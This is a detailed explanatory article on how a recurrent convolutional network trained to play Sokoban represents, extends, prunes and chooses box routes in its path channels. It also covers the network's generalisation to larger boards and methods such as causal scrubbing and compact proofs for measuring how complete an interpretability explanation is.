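The channel edits did better than even the probes' best-case figures, by about 4 percentage points for boxes and 32 for the agent. One possible reason is that a probe reads all channels at the same square, but a path in a shifted channel lies one square away, so an edit through the probe may change the right channel in the wrong place. Probes may also give weight to channels that correlate with the plan but aren't part of it. The channel edits' greater control over the agent is good evidence that the labels are closer than the probes to the variables the network uses.

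### Removing what the channels carry between moves

The edits show that the path channels can change a move, but not that the network depends on them to carry its plan forward, since it could rebuild the plan from the board before every move. The team tested for this dependence with an ablation they call a single-step cache. It replaces the values that a group of channels has built up over the game with values that the network can compute in a single step, which removes any information that took several moves to work out.

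Ablating the 59 path channels this way reduced the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, while ablating the 37 others reduced it by 10.5%. If these drops are relative to the original solve rate of 76.6%, the network still solved about 32% of levels in the first case and 69% in the second.

However, there are more path channels than other channels, and ablating 59 channels could do more damage than ablating 37, whatever they contain. The team therefore ablated a random 37 of the path channels. The solve rate fell by 41.3%, almost four times as much as when they ablated the 37 other channels. Group size cannot explain the result, so the path channels must hold most of what the network carries from one move to the next.

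The network may still need the other 37 channels, even though this ablation causes only a small drop for them. A channel that marks targets loses almost nothing in this ablation, because the targets are visible on every board. Yet when the team ablated L1H10, one of the eight entity channels, in an informal check, play changed on 18 of 20 levels. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the 21 unlabelled channels as not very useful, but the single-step cache cannot support that description, since an unlabelled channel could be essential within each move and carry nothing over to the next.

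## How the weights build, prune and choose a plan

The labels show where the network keeps its plan. How the plan gets there depends on the kernels between the path channels. Each kernel sets how activity on one square changes the squares around it. *Interpreting learned search*, the June 2025 version of the FAR.AI paper by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, traces this process through the weights. Short path segments appear near the boxes and targets and grow towards each other. A segment that reaches a dead end shrinks back, and when a box has two possible routes, one suppresses the other.

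A convolution applies the same weights to every square at every tick, so the network has no separate phases for building a plan and choosing one. On a new level, though, their effects appear in roughly that order.

### Path segments at both ends

At the start of a level the hidden state is empty, so the first path segments have to come from the board image, through the merged 9×9 filters that connect it to the gates. The team plotted the filters leading to the $o$ gates of the bottom layer's box-movement channels for all four directions. A box or the agent activates squares up to a few steps ahead of it in the channel's direction, while a target activates squares on its opposite side. In a box-right channel, for example, a box activates squares to its right and a target activates squares to its left, because a box moving right would reach the target from the left.

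The filters differ in detail. The one for L0H17, a box-right channel, starts segments only at the agent and the box, so rightward segments that begin at a target must come from other channels. According to the team's notes, L1H25, one of the combined channels, responds to all possible paths leading to targets. The team suspects it helps start the process.

Computer scientists call a search that starts from both ends bidirectional. Two segments growing at the same speed meet in half the time one would need to cover the whole distance. Bush and colleagues had already seen this pattern in the Cambridge network, where the plan their probe decoded grew from boxes and targets in parallel during the first few steps. The two findings support each other because one comes from weights and the other from activations in a separately trained network.

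### Straight on or round a corner

The first segments are only a few squares long. Plan extension kernels, which connect path channels to one another, make them longer.

An active box-right channel on a square means that a box will move right from there. The box will then stand one square further right, and the simplest continuation is another push in the same direction, so a straight extension kernel activates the same channel on the square to the right. This forward extension lengthens paths that start at a box. Other straight kernels work backward. If a box is going to move right from a square, it probably reached that square from the left, so these kernels activate the channel on the square to the left, which lengthens paths that start at a target.

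Turning kernels pass activity between channels for different directions. A single kernel from a box-right channel to a box-down channel can add a turn at either end of a path. It extends the path forward by activating "down" on the square to the right, where the box could turn, and backward by activating "down" on the square above, since the box might have come from there before moving right.

The straight kernels have larger weights than the turning kernels, so a path continues straight as long as it can, and the weaker turning signal takes effect mainly where the straight extension stops. In their conference slides, Taufeeque and colleagues likewise say that plans first extend straight along each direction, then add turns near walls or where they meet a perpendicular path.

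In Sokoban, a push moves a box one square in the direction of the push. The network learned this rule without anyone programming it in, and these kernels encode it. The team therefore describes the kernels as a transition model. The model is narrow because a kernel moves the mark for one box and does not produce the whole board after the push. Taufeeque and colleagues note that the network handles each box separately. A kernel between two box channels also does not check whether the agent can get behind the box to push it.

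The neat pattern of weights appears in averages over many pairs of channels. When the team plotted the individual kernels from one box-down channel to another, many had the ideal pattern but most did not, so a single kernel may be misleading. The network can still extend paths reliably because each gate adds up many kernels' contributions, and their irregularities can partly cancel. Scaling the weights up makes paths reach further on boards larger than those used in training, which is better evidence that the weights control extension.

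The kernels should extend a path equally well in any open direction, but paths tend to grow towards boxes and targets if the box and target are no more than about 10 to 15 squares apart. Taufeeque and colleagues cannot yet explain this. The combined channel L0H15 may contribute, since its activity is positive in the area around each target.

### Where a path stops

On their own, the extension kernels would extend a path past its target and into the nearest wall. In a box-right channel, activity on a target square would mean pushing the box back off the target, which carries a one-point penalty.

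The network stops paths from extending too far by adding negative signals to the path channels at targets, next to boxes and at walls. To find the source of these signals, the team measured direct effects, which are how much each input channel adds to a gate on each square. They did this for the box-right channel L1H13, which receives a finished path from L0H17 in the layer below. The forward and backward kernels extend that path too far at both ends, onto the target and around the box. The encoder and the target channels of the bottom layer cancel the excess by adding negative amounts on the same squares. The agent-movement channels have similar stops at the agent's square and at the boxes.

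The direct effects show that the negative signals are in the right places, but not what would happen without those signals. The team tested that at walls, where the same kind of signal has a second use.

### Backing out of a dead end

The network can remove a path with the same weights that built it. A kernel multiplies its input activity by its weights, so it carries negative values from square to square in the same way as positive ones. The backward kernels carry a negative value from the far end of a path towards the beginning, and the forward kernels carry one from the beginning towards the end.

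A small example with invented weights illustrates this. A row has a box on its first square, then three open squares and a wall, and one channel represents moving right. At each update, an open square's new value is its left neighbour's value plus twice its right neighbour's, limited to the range from −1 to 1. The left neighbour's term stands in for the forward kernel and the right neighbour's for the backward kernel. The box's square receives a constant 1 in place of a left neighbour's value. The wall's value starts at 0 and becomes −1 once the path has reached the square beside it.

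| Update | Box's square | Second square | Third square | Fourth square | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 7 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The path grows by one square per update until it meets the wall. At update 5, the fourth square receives 1 from its left neighbour and 2 × (−1) from the wall, which makes −1, and the path then shrinks by one square per update. At update 8, the box's own square would turn negative too, and another direction could then take over there. If the wall's value had been 1 instead of −1 at update 4, every square would have stayed at 1.

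The real channels have continuous values, and a negative signal need not travel along a whole path. In the abstract of the ICLR version, Taufeeque and colleagues describe the signal as pruning the last few steps so that an alternative plan can emerge.

#### The level with three decision points

To follow this process, the team built a 20×20 level large enough to contain a long dead end. The backward path from the target has to pass three points, which they call D1, D2 and D3.

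1. By the first tick of the second move, one path is growing forward from the box and another backward from the target.
2. The backward path reaches D1, where it can continue upwards or turn left. Going up means marking squares in a box-down channel, since the box would come down that column. Turning left means marking squares in a box-right channel.
3. The straight kernel has larger weights than the turning kernel, so "down" is much more active than "right" at D1. The two directions inhibit each other, and the path continues upwards.
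4. At D2 the path hits a wall. The turning kernel takes over, and the path continues in the box-right channel L2H9 until it hits another wall at D3. (The paper's text has the path turning right at D2, but a path that grows backward in a box-right channel extends to the left.)
5. At D3 the $o$ gate of L2H9, which can reverse the sign of the channel's output, becomes strongly negative, and so does the channel.
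6. The forward kernels of L2H9 carry the negative value from D3 back to D2. The "down" activity at D1 then weakens, presumably because the negative value continues round the corner and down the column.
7. With "down" weaker, "right" becomes active at D1. The path grows along this new route and joins the one coming from the box.

The Sokoban network seems to be able to backtrack without the record of untried branches that a conventional backtracking program keeps. The turning kernel keeps sending its weak signal to the "right" channel at D1 at every tick, and the signal takes effect when the inhibition from "down" weakens.

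The path had reached D3 by step 5, tick 1, and the correct plan was in place by step 9, tick 1, counting both steps and ticks from zero. The correction therefore took at most 12 ticks, or four moves, which may be one reason thinking steps at the start help.

#### Changing the sign at the wall

To check that the negative signal causes the retreat, the team replaced the activations on the wall squares near D3 with their absolute values. The path no longer retreated. Instead, the network joined the two paths through the wall, and its plan sent the box right across squares the box could not enter.

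They then looked for the same effect across 512 levels. They selected moments when a planned square's activity fell by more than half in one step, just after a neighbouring square had been negative in the path channel. Each time, they made the neighbour's value positive and counted the intervention as successful if the planned square no longer lost activity. It succeeded in 85.1% (±5.0 points) of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% (±3.3 points) for short-term channels.

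Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the gap to other uses of negative values in short-term channels. These channels also become negative when one direction suppresses another, and when the network avoids pushes that would leave a box stuck. A planned square that loses activity for one of these reasons will keep losing it, whatever happens to its neighbour. The team expects a higher score if such cases are excluded, but has not shown this. L2H9, the channel in the 20×20 level, is long-term, so that example comes from the group where the mechanism is more reliable.

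Taking the absolute value also replaces the negative signal with an equally strong positive one, which the extension kernels will carry to the neighbouring squares, supporting the path there. Some of the successes may therefore come from this added support rather than from removing the negative signal. Setting the value to zero would separate the two effects. The test covers only losses of activity that followed a negative neighbour, so 85.1% is not the share of all abandoned paths that the network prunes this way.

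### Two routes for one box

Sometimes a box has more than one open route to its target. The team built a level in which the target lies below and to the right of the box, and the box can reach it equally well by going down and then right or right and then down. They tracked the network's choice by adding the activations of the box-down channel L1H17 and the box-right channel L1H13.

At the second tick of the level, both routes are already visible. The network marks the squares below the box "down" and the squares to its right "right". It also marks the squares to the left of the target "right" and those above the target "down". These four segments are the beginnings and ends of the two routes. Over the next two moves, the straight kernels lengthen the segments and the turning kernels join them at the corners.

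The box's own square is on both routes and is active at about the same strength in both channels, although the box can leave in only one direction. The winner-takes-all mechanism chooses between them. The kernels between short-term path channels for different directions have negative weights on average, so each direction reduces the activity of the others on the same square. A direction's connections to itself are positive. Together with the sigmoid in the gates, these weights approximately select the largest value and suppress the rest.

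A second example with invented weights shows how quickly a small lead can grow. Let $a$ be the activity for "down" on the box's square and $b$ the activity for "right". At each update,

$$a \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}(1.5a - 0.8b,\ 0,\ 1)$$

$$b \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}(1.5b - 0.8a,\ 0,\ 1)$$

Both lines use the values from before the update, and "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1.

| Update | Down ($a$) | Right ($b$) |
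|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.275 |
| 2 | 0.365 | 0.101 |
| 3 | 0.467 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.701 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

At the third update, the formula gives about −0.14 for $b$, which the clip raises to 0. Both directions lose activity at first, but the difference between them grows by a factor of 2.3 (1.5 + 0.8) at each update until one direction reaches zero. After that, nothing inhibits "down", and it rises to its maximum.

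If both had started at exactly 0.50, they would have faded together without a winner. This doesn't happen in the real network because "down" reinforces itself more strongly than "right" does. Down therefore wins on the box's square, and the choice is final by the third tick of the second move, four ticks after both routes became visible. This preference is probably an accident of training, like the uneven numbers of channels per direction.

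The routes share only the box's square and the target, so inhibition on the box's square cannot directly remove the rest of the losing route. The rest of it still disappears, presumably because the extension kernels spread the loss of activity along the route, as they do from a wall.

The team tested the mechanism by setting the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero. Both routes then stayed active, and the network chose neither. The same happens in the invented example if the −0.8 terms are removed: both values rise to 1 by the second update. This ablation is more specific than the one at the wall because it removes only the connections thought to produce the choice and adds nothing in their place.

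In the two-route level, the hidden state contains two complete candidate routes at the same time, and one removes the other. This bears on the multi-step heuristics that Taufeeque and colleagues could not rule out in 2024, because a heuristic that only waits for information from across the board would not need to hold both routes.

#### When the longer route wins

When two routes are equally long, a small difference in weights determines which one the network chooses. Otherwise, it usually chooses the shorter route, because that route's two ends meet sooner. Once a route connects a box to a target, its activity becomes stronger and suppresses the alternatives.

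This suggests that the network selects the route that connects first, whatever its length. The team tested this on a level with a short and a long route. They set the initial hidden state so that each route was already drawn except for two squares. The network extended both and chose the longer one, because the straight kernels brought it to the target with higher activity. So the network normally finds short routes without comparing their lengths. Taufeeque and colleagues still compare the activations to a value function, though whether the activations count as one depends on how strictly one defines the term.

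### Moves already made

At the first tick after the agent makes a move, the encoder's agent and box filters cancel that step in the plan by sending the path channels a signal that often has the opposite sign to the plan.

Stopping signals keep the backward extension kernels from restoring the cancelled square at the next tick, which they could otherwise do because the square lies directly behind a path that is still active. In the box-right channel L1H13, the encoder adds negative amounts at the agent's square and the square to the left of the box, so the path begins at the box's new position. As the agent and boxes move through the level, they remove the plan behind them one square at a time.

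Cancelling a move also frees its square for any later push that a long-term channel holds there. For down, left and right, activity in the long-term channels falls after the earlier move happens, as expected if the later push passes to the short-term channels. The box-up channel L0H24 is an exception. It stays active even after the short-term channels start to represent the same push, so the transfer looks more like copying. The team counts L0H24 as long-term because of this continued activity.

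### Why several layers carry the same plan

A path channel could extend a plan on its own, using a kernel from the channel to itself, but only by at most three squares per move. This is because each layer runs once per tick and a 3×3 kernel reaches only one square.

The plan grows faster because several layers hold copies of it. Within one tick, a path can pass from a channel in the bottom layer to a channel for the same direction in the middle layer, and then to the top layer, gaining one square at each step. The top layer's output returns to the bottom layer at the next tick, so a path that follows this route can grow by three squares per tick, or nine per move. If it also grows from both ends, a 16-square path could in principle be complete within one move, instead of the three moves needed with single channels.

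These are upper limits because turns have weaker weights, a signal may need several ticks to build up, and the channels are spread unevenly over the layers. The six box-down channels are all in the bottom and middle layers, and the three box-up channels are in the bottom and top layers. Combined channels may fill some of the gaps. For example, L2H18 in the top layer marks pushes down and to the left, but its activity is noisy at first and settles later than that of the box-down channels.

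The copies can also conflict while a plan is still changing, because each layer updates its own copy from slightly different inputs. The winner-takes-all kernels reduce these conflicts by suppressing the weaker directions.

The copies make ablations harder to interpret. When the team removed L1H9, a combined channel that seems to hold alternative routes as well as the chosen one, the network still solved the levels, though some of its solutions were slightly longer. Such a small effect could mean the channel does little, or that other channels carry much of the same plan.

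## Trying the explanation on larger boards, other training runs and earlier checkpoints

The account of path channels and extension kernels comes from one finished network that learned on 10×10 boards. If the account is right, it should help predict what the same weights do on larger boards. If the algorithm is a natural solution for this design, networks trained from other random weights should end up with similar kernels. Copies of the network saved during training should show the mechanism taking shape.

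### Replacing the output block

The three recurrent layers are convolutional, so they can run on a board of any size, but the output block takes exactly 3,200 numbers. For their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the output block with a much smaller readout. A linear probe for each of the four moves scores every square using that square's 32 hidden-state values in the top layer. For each move, the readout combines the average score over the whole board, the maximum score and the share of squares with a positive score, then picks the move with the highest total.

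The original block has about 0.8 million parameters and the readout has 135, which is consistent with 32 weights for each of the four probes, three for the summaries and one constant per move. Of the three summaries, the average has the largest weight (1.21, against 0.21 for the share and −0.06 for the maximum). This agrees with the later finding that the pooled-next-action channels spread the next move over the whole board.

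The team fitted the combination on 3,000 levels so that the readout would choose the same moves as the original block. The two agreed on 83% of moves there and on 77.9% in medium-difficulty validation levels. At the lower rate, the readout would differ from the original block six or seven times in a 30-step solution. Many of these differences may be harmless, since the network plans again from wherever the agent ends up, but a single wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Results with the readout therefore probably understate what the recurrent layers can do.

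### Levels made by people

The team tested this version on Sokoban levels that Borgar Þorsteinsson had collected by 2009, with a limit of 1,000 steps per level.

| Size of level | Levels | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No larger than 10×10 | 486 | 221 | 45% |
| One dimension above 10 | 203 | 38 | 19% |
| Both dimensions above 10 | 484 | 64 | 13% |

The largest levels it solved measured 18×21 and 14×27. Each has 378 squares, nearly four times as many as a training board.

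The levels also differ greatly in difficulty, so size alone does not explain the falling solve rate. The network solved 14 of the 19 levels in the Sokoban Jr. 1 set that exceed 10 squares in both dimensions, but none of the 40 levels in the Nabokosmos set, none of which is that large. Taufeeque and colleagues note that the network scored higher on levels that people consider easier, and that they themselves struggled with the sets where it solved nothing.

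Two to four thinking steps helped a little on most sets, and further steps usually added nothing. One level needed 128 thinking steps. The network solved another level with up to 16 steps but failed it with 32 or more, so extra steps can also make a plan worse.

These successes show that much of the computation doesn't depend on the size of the training board. A plan that grows from square to square should have this property, but so should any rule of thumb that uses only nearby squares.

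Bush and colleagues kept the board size the same but built levels with extra boxes and targets, levels without the agent, and levels in which walls appeared or disappeared during play. In the examples they chose, the Cambridge network still formed box routes that the probe could read, but these examples don't show how often it would do so across many levels. Planning without an agent on the board is consistent with the FAR.AI account, in which box paths can start from the boxes and targets alone.

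### Why long corridors defeat the network

The team's zig-zag levels are a more specific test because they are long but otherwise straightforward. The agent has to push boxes from the left side to targets on the right through a series of vertical lanes, a pattern that can fill a square board of any size. The network solved these levels up to 15×15, which has five lanes, and failed from 16×16 upwards. On the larger boards, it pushed boxes through some of the lanes but did not find the rest of the route.

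Thinking steps made no difference. If the path merely needed more ticks to cover the distance, waiting would have helped.

In their 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the failures on larger boards to activity in the path channels fading as a path gets longer, which waiting cannot fix. They enlarged the level with three decision points, and the network solved it at 20×20 but not at 30×30 or 40×40. On the 40×40 board, the plan died out after 10 to 15 squares. In their explanation, training on 10×10 boards made the kernels only strong enough for the distances found there. The reach must also depend on the layout, because the route through a 15×15 zig-zag is presumably much longer than 15 squares.

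A simple calculation shows how sensitive the reach is to the size of the weights. Suppose each extension passes on 80% of a square's activity. After 15 squares only 3.5% is left, and after 40 squares almost nothing. With weights 1.2 times as large, each extension passes on 96%, which leaves 54% after 15 squares and 20% after 40. With weights 1.4 times as large, each extension passes on 112%, so the activity no longer fades. These percentages are only illustrative, because the real gates add up many inputs and cap the result.

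The team then made this kind of change to the trained network without retraining it, multiplying by 1.2 all the kernels that carry hidden-state values into the gates, whether from the layer below or from the layer's own previous output. The network now solved zig-zag levels up to 25×25 and the level with three decision points up to 40×40. Plots of the box-movement channels show the paths staying active over longer distances. On much larger boards the activity faded again, as it would in the calculation with 96%.

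The team had known about the zig-zag failures since 2024, so explaining them afterwards was not a prediction. The repair is better evidence, because the team used the diagnosis to choose which weights to change and in which direction, and the change worked.

The paper is inconsistent about the size of the change. According to the main text, a factor of 1.4 solved the 40×40 level, but the appendix gives the factor as 1.2. In the appendix, the plan at 1.4 got stuck in a loop and could not backtrack, while activity on other squares changed chaotically from step to step. The correct figure is probably 1.2, because the appendix describes the experiment in more detail and includes plots at both settings. The loop at 1.4 also fits the calculation, since wrong paths would stop fading along with the right ones.

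The main text also describes the change as scaling the path extension kernels, but the change strengthened every kernel to or from the entity and unlabelled channels too, as well as the inhibition between directions. The repair worked less well when the team scaled only the kernels of the path channels, and also when it scaled every weight in the network. The first result counts against the simplest version of the diagnosis, in which the extension kernels alone are too weak. Other channels may help to keep a path active, or the kernels that extend paths may have to stay in proportion to those that stop them.

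### Four more training runs

Taufeeque and colleagues also examined four other DRC(3,3) networks they had trained with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and other random parts of training. Inspecting 96 channels by eye in each network would have been slow, so they wrote an automatic rule based on each channel's AUC for predicting moves.

The rule tests every channel with each direction, both signs and a range of offsets. It labels the channel as a path channel if the AUC for predicting future box or agent moves exceeds 0.95 over the short-term or the long-term range. A short-term channel must also predict the next step better than the fiftieth, and a long-term channel must do the reverse. Separate versions of the rule find the next-action channels.

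The team checked the rule against their manual labels for the original network. The rule identified all four pooled-next-action channels and three of the four grid-next-action channels. Its F1 score for the box and agent channels was 73.7%.

| Network | Box | Agent | Short-term | Long-term | Grid-next-action | Pooled-next-action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31 | 7 | 33 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
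| Second run | 21 | 7 | 26 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Third run | 28 | 8 | 31 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Fourth run | 27 | 8 | 30 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Fifth run | 27 | 6 | 28 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

The paper labels the original network's row "Manual", but the row lists 31 box-movement channels and the manual inventory has 20. The row therefore appears to contain the rule's own results. If so, at least 11 of the 31 have a different label in the inventory, and many of these are probably combined channels that respond to several directions. This makes the counts more useful for comparing the five networks than for establishing how many box channels any of them has. The rule probably failed to detect the missing next-action channels, since it also fails to detect one in the original network.

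Every network has both short-term and long-term channels, although the second run has only two long-term ones. When the team averaged the kernels between box-movement channels, all the networks showed forward and backward extension. The rule for selecting channels uses only their activity, not the weights between them, so it did not guarantee this result.

The evidence for the winner-takes-all mechanism is less uniform. According to a figure caption in the paper, the pattern appears in all the networks, but according to the accompanying text it appears in "most", and connections between different directions need only be "negative or weaker". A connection that is weaker but still positive would not suppress a rival route, so "most" is the safer reading.

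These comparisons make it unlikely that the original network's algorithm was a fluke of one training run. But they compare average weights and don't repeat the interventions that showed what the weights do in the original network. All five networks have the same design and learned the same game, so the results do not show whether networks of other designs plan this way.

### When the mechanism appears in training

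To date the winner-takes-all mechanism, Taufeeque and colleagues went back to checkpoints, the copies of the original network saved during its 2 billion steps of training. At each checkpoint they calculated two averages over the kernels between short-term box-movement channels. One, $s$, is the average weight from a direction to itself, and the other, $x$, is the average weight from one direction to another. They combined the two into a single measure:

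$$\frac{s - x}{|s| + |x|}$$

The measure equals 1 when $s$ is positive and $x$ is negative, as the mechanism requires, and −1 when the signs are reversed. It was about −1 for the first 10 million steps, then rose quickly to 1 at about 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through training.

However, when the two averages have opposite signs, the measure depends only on which one is positive. Weights of 0.001 and −0.001 score 1, and so do weights of 0.5 and −0.2, which are roughly the values late in training. The early score of −1 therefore means little, since both averages were then close to zero. The pattern of signs was in place by 19 million steps, but the inhibition may not yet have been strong enough to choose between two routes.

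The paper also states that extension kernels and winner-takes-all kernels emerge in distinct phases, but it measures only the winner-takes-all pattern. The analysis apparently applies the finished network's channel labels to earlier checkpoints, but a channel that marks downward pushes in the finished network may not have done so at 10 million steps.

Bush and colleagues saved the Cambridge network every million steps for the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps. They trained new probes at each checkpoint because the moves the probes must predict change as the agent learns. They then gave the network five thinking steps at the start of a level and measured how much the decoded plan improved between the first and fifteenth ticks, and how many of 1,000 medium levels the network could solve only with the extra time.

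Checkpoints with more accurate probes solved more additional levels when given extra thinking steps, and so did checkpoints at which the plan improved more during those steps. Bush and colleagues take this as a sign that the network uses the plan representations when it benefits from extra time. If the benefit had appeared long before probes could read a plan, that would have counted against their explanation.

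The correlation cannot show that the plan causes the gain from thinking steps, because a network improves at many things early in training. Probes may also become more accurate partly because the agent behaves more consistently, since no probe can predict almost random moves. A more direct test would be to disrupt the plan at successive checkpoints and see whether the gain disappears.

The FAR.AI network's checkpoints cover a much longer period of training. In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues compared its solve rates with eight thinking steps and with none. Most of the gain from the thinking steps appeared within the first 70 million training steps, and it grew a little more until about 200 million. The winner-takes-all mechanism may have formed before the gain and made it possible, but the dates are too rough to confirm this.

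After 200 million training steps, the gain from thinking steps held steady on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones. The team speculates that the network learned when to take extra time on medium levels, and so needed less forced waiting. It was also failing fewer medium levels without thinking steps, which left less room for improvement. Hard levels still left plenty of room, and at the end of training, six thinking steps raised the solve rate on them from 42.8% to 49.7%.

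## How much of the network is explained, and how to measure it

Taufeeque and colleagues describe their work on the FAR.AI network as partial. In the abstract of the ICLR version, they also say that the kernels between path channels represent only part of a transition model. Some of the network's behaviour is still unexplained, and some of its channels have no known role. Measuring how much remains unexplained is harder, because the result depends on what one counts.

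### Behaviour that nobody can explain yet

The path channels show how a box gets its route but not which box the agent will push next. Taufeeque and colleagues saw the agent carry out part of its plan for one box, work on another, and then return to the first, which saved walking. The researchers do not know how or when the network decides to switch.

This is a serious gap, because the order of pushes often determines whether a level can be solved. In one level that the network solved only after six thinking steps, the extra time changed which box it delivered first. The known mechanisms explain how more ticks can lengthen and correct each box's route, but not why the network delivers one box before another.

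Small changes to a level, such as moving the agent by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can also make the network choose a different plan, even though they don't affect which plan is best. The winner-takes-all mechanism may be responsible, since it amplifies small differences between plans until only one remains, but the team has not traced any of these switches to its cause.

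The tendency of paths to grow towards boxes and targets within 10 to 15 squares of each other is also unexplained. Plans on the 40×40 board died out after about the same distance, so fading activity might explain the range but would not explain the direction of growth.

Taufeeque and colleagues also mention heuristics that keep the network from pushing a box into a position where it would be stuck, but they do not identify the circuit that detects such positions.

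### Counting channels and kernels

Of the 21 unlabelled channels, eleven are in the bottom layer, eight in the middle and two in the top. Taufeeque and colleagues are confident that these channels influence the next move only through the short-term path channels, because several of those predict the move with an AUC above 99%. But a channel can predict a move very well without being the only route to it, and the two unlabelled channels in the top layer connect directly to the output block. The edits to the next-action channels changed the agent's move about 99% of the time, which is better evidence that little influence bypasses the known route.

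It is also unclear how much the unlabelled channels matter. The paper describes them as not very useful in its table of channels, but as sometimes important in its main text, where they also seem to play a part on harder levels. The cache ablation cannot settle this, partly because its 10.5% drop in solve rate comes from ablating all 37 channels outside the path group, 16 of which have labels. A more direct test would be to fill only the 21 unlabelled channels with values from other levels and count how many levels the network still solves.

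The figure of 75 labelled channels is generous. The team's informal notes give a correlation for L0H7, a combined channel, but no description. In the same notes, the team calls another combined channel, L2H25, unclear and suggests that one of its squares tracks either time or value.

The gap looks larger when counted in kernels instead of channels. The hidden-state channels feed the gates through 24,576 kernels. According to the paper's channel lists, 15,084 of these (61%) connect two labelled channels, and the other 39% have an unlabelled channel at one or both ends. Only 1,092 kernels (4%) connect one box-movement channel to another, and most of the evidence for path extension and the winner-takes-all mechanism comes from these. These percentages are a poor measure of each group's share of the computation, because one strong kernel can matter more than a hundred weak ones.

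### How much activity the labels account for

The regressions that the team used to check its labels provide another measure. The squared correlation between a channel's fitted and real activations is the share of the variance in the real activations that the fit explains.

| Group | Channels | Correlation | Variance explained | Explained by the current board alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | 66.4% | 44% | 4% |
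| Agent movement and next action | 18 | 50.8% | 26% | 2% |
| Combined | 29 | 48.0% | 23% | 5% |
| Entity | 8 | 76.7% | 59% | 50% |
| Unlabelled | 21 | 40.2% | 16% | 2% |

Squaring each group's average correlation slightly understates the result. Squaring each channel's correlation before averaging gives 46%, 27%, 26% and 63% for the four labelled groups. By either method, the average over all 96 channels is about 30%.

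These figures are lower bounds, since on-or-off features cannot match everything a channel does. A low figure can also be misleading. L2H28, the next-action channel for moving up, has a correlation of 15.4%, which corresponds to 2% of the variance, yet edits to its group almost always changed the agent's move. The channel is supposed to mark the agent's square when the next move is up, and none of the 17 features marks exactly that.

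The correlations can also overstate how well the labels describe the channels. Each regression could combine all 17 features with whatever coefficients fit best, while a label usually names only one or two of them. L1H3, an unlabelled channel, reached a correlation of 68.3%, higher than the average for box-movement channels. Its activity is evidently related to the board and the agent's future moves, but nobody has found a simple description of the relationship. The regressions also don't test the explanation of how the network's weights produce the activity.

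Researchers have no agreed measure of an explanation's faithfulness, which is how well it matches what the network computes, or of its completeness, which is how much of the computation it covers. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, lists this gap among the field's main problems. Researchers have, however, developed some stricter tests.

### Swapping activations that should be equivalent

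An ordinary ablation can show that a component matters, but not that the proposed explanation of why it matters is correct. Lawrence Chan, Adrià Garriga-Alonso and colleagues designed a test for this in *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Garriga-Alonso later worked on both Sokoban networks.

In one illustration, a network receives three numbers and has to report whether the first or the second is greater than 3. Suppose a researcher thinks that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the two answers, and C is irrelevant. The first number is greater than 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so if the explanation is right, A's activation on one input can replace its activation on the other without affecting the network's answer.

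Causal scrubbing makes as many of these replacements as the explanation allows:

1. The researcher writes the explanation as a graph of steps and matches each step to a component of the network.
2. The algorithm picks a test input and starts from the network's output.
3. For each component that the explanation treats as important, it picks a random input on which that step has the same result, and uses the activation from there. For unimportant components, it uses the activation from any random input.
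4. It does the same for the components that feed into those, and so on back to the input. A single run therefore mixes activations from many inputs.
5. The researcher compares the performance of the scrubbed network with that of the original.

A large drop in performance means that the explanation leaves out something the network uses. Redwood Research takes replacement activations from real inputs because using zeros or averages can put the network into states that never occur in normal use, with unpredictable effects. The test cannot catch every wrong explanation, because it checks only whether activations are interchangeable where the explanation treats them as equivalent, not whether they mean what the researcher thinks they mean.

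Taufeeque and colleagues do not report causal scrubbing of the Sokoban network. To try it on the box-down channel L1H17, one would replace its activity on a square with its activity from another level where a box will also be pushed down from that square. The network would probably play badly afterwards. According to the team's explanation, the strength of a path's activity determines which route survives, but the replacement is matched only on whether a push will happen. It could therefore swap strong activity for weak activity and reverse the choice of route. To pass the test, the explanation would have to include what sets the strength.

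The calculation would also be large, because the hidden state has 9,600 values (96 channels of 100 squares) and the plan at the tenth move depends on up to 30 earlier ticks.

### Proving a minimum accuracy

A compact proof uses an explanation of how a network works to guarantee that it reaches at least a certain accuracy. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) write a program that computes a number from the network's weights, and they prove that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy. They measure the proof's length by how much arithmetic the program needs.

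Running the network on every possible input gives its exact accuracy but takes the most arithmetic. An explanation lets the program skip cases, but the program must assume the worst case for anything the explanation doesn't cover. A good explanation therefore lets the program guarantee a high accuracy with little arithmetic.

Gross and colleagues tested this on transformers, the type of network used in language models, with one layer and one attention head. The networks had to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, and their average accuracy across 151 training runs was 99.92%. The networks give more attention to larger numbers and copy the number that receives the most. Attention grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one in the number.

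| What the proof uses | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation: all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.9% | 2³⁰ (1.1 billion) |
| The network's division into separate paths | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ (16,000) |
| The full explanation | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% | 2¹³ (8,000) |
| The full explanation, with a cruder way of adding components | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% | 2¹³ (8,000) |

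Unexplained dimensions are the free values still needed to describe the network's behaviour if the structure assumed in the proof is correct. Counting them comes closer to measuring how much an explanation leaves out than counting labels does.

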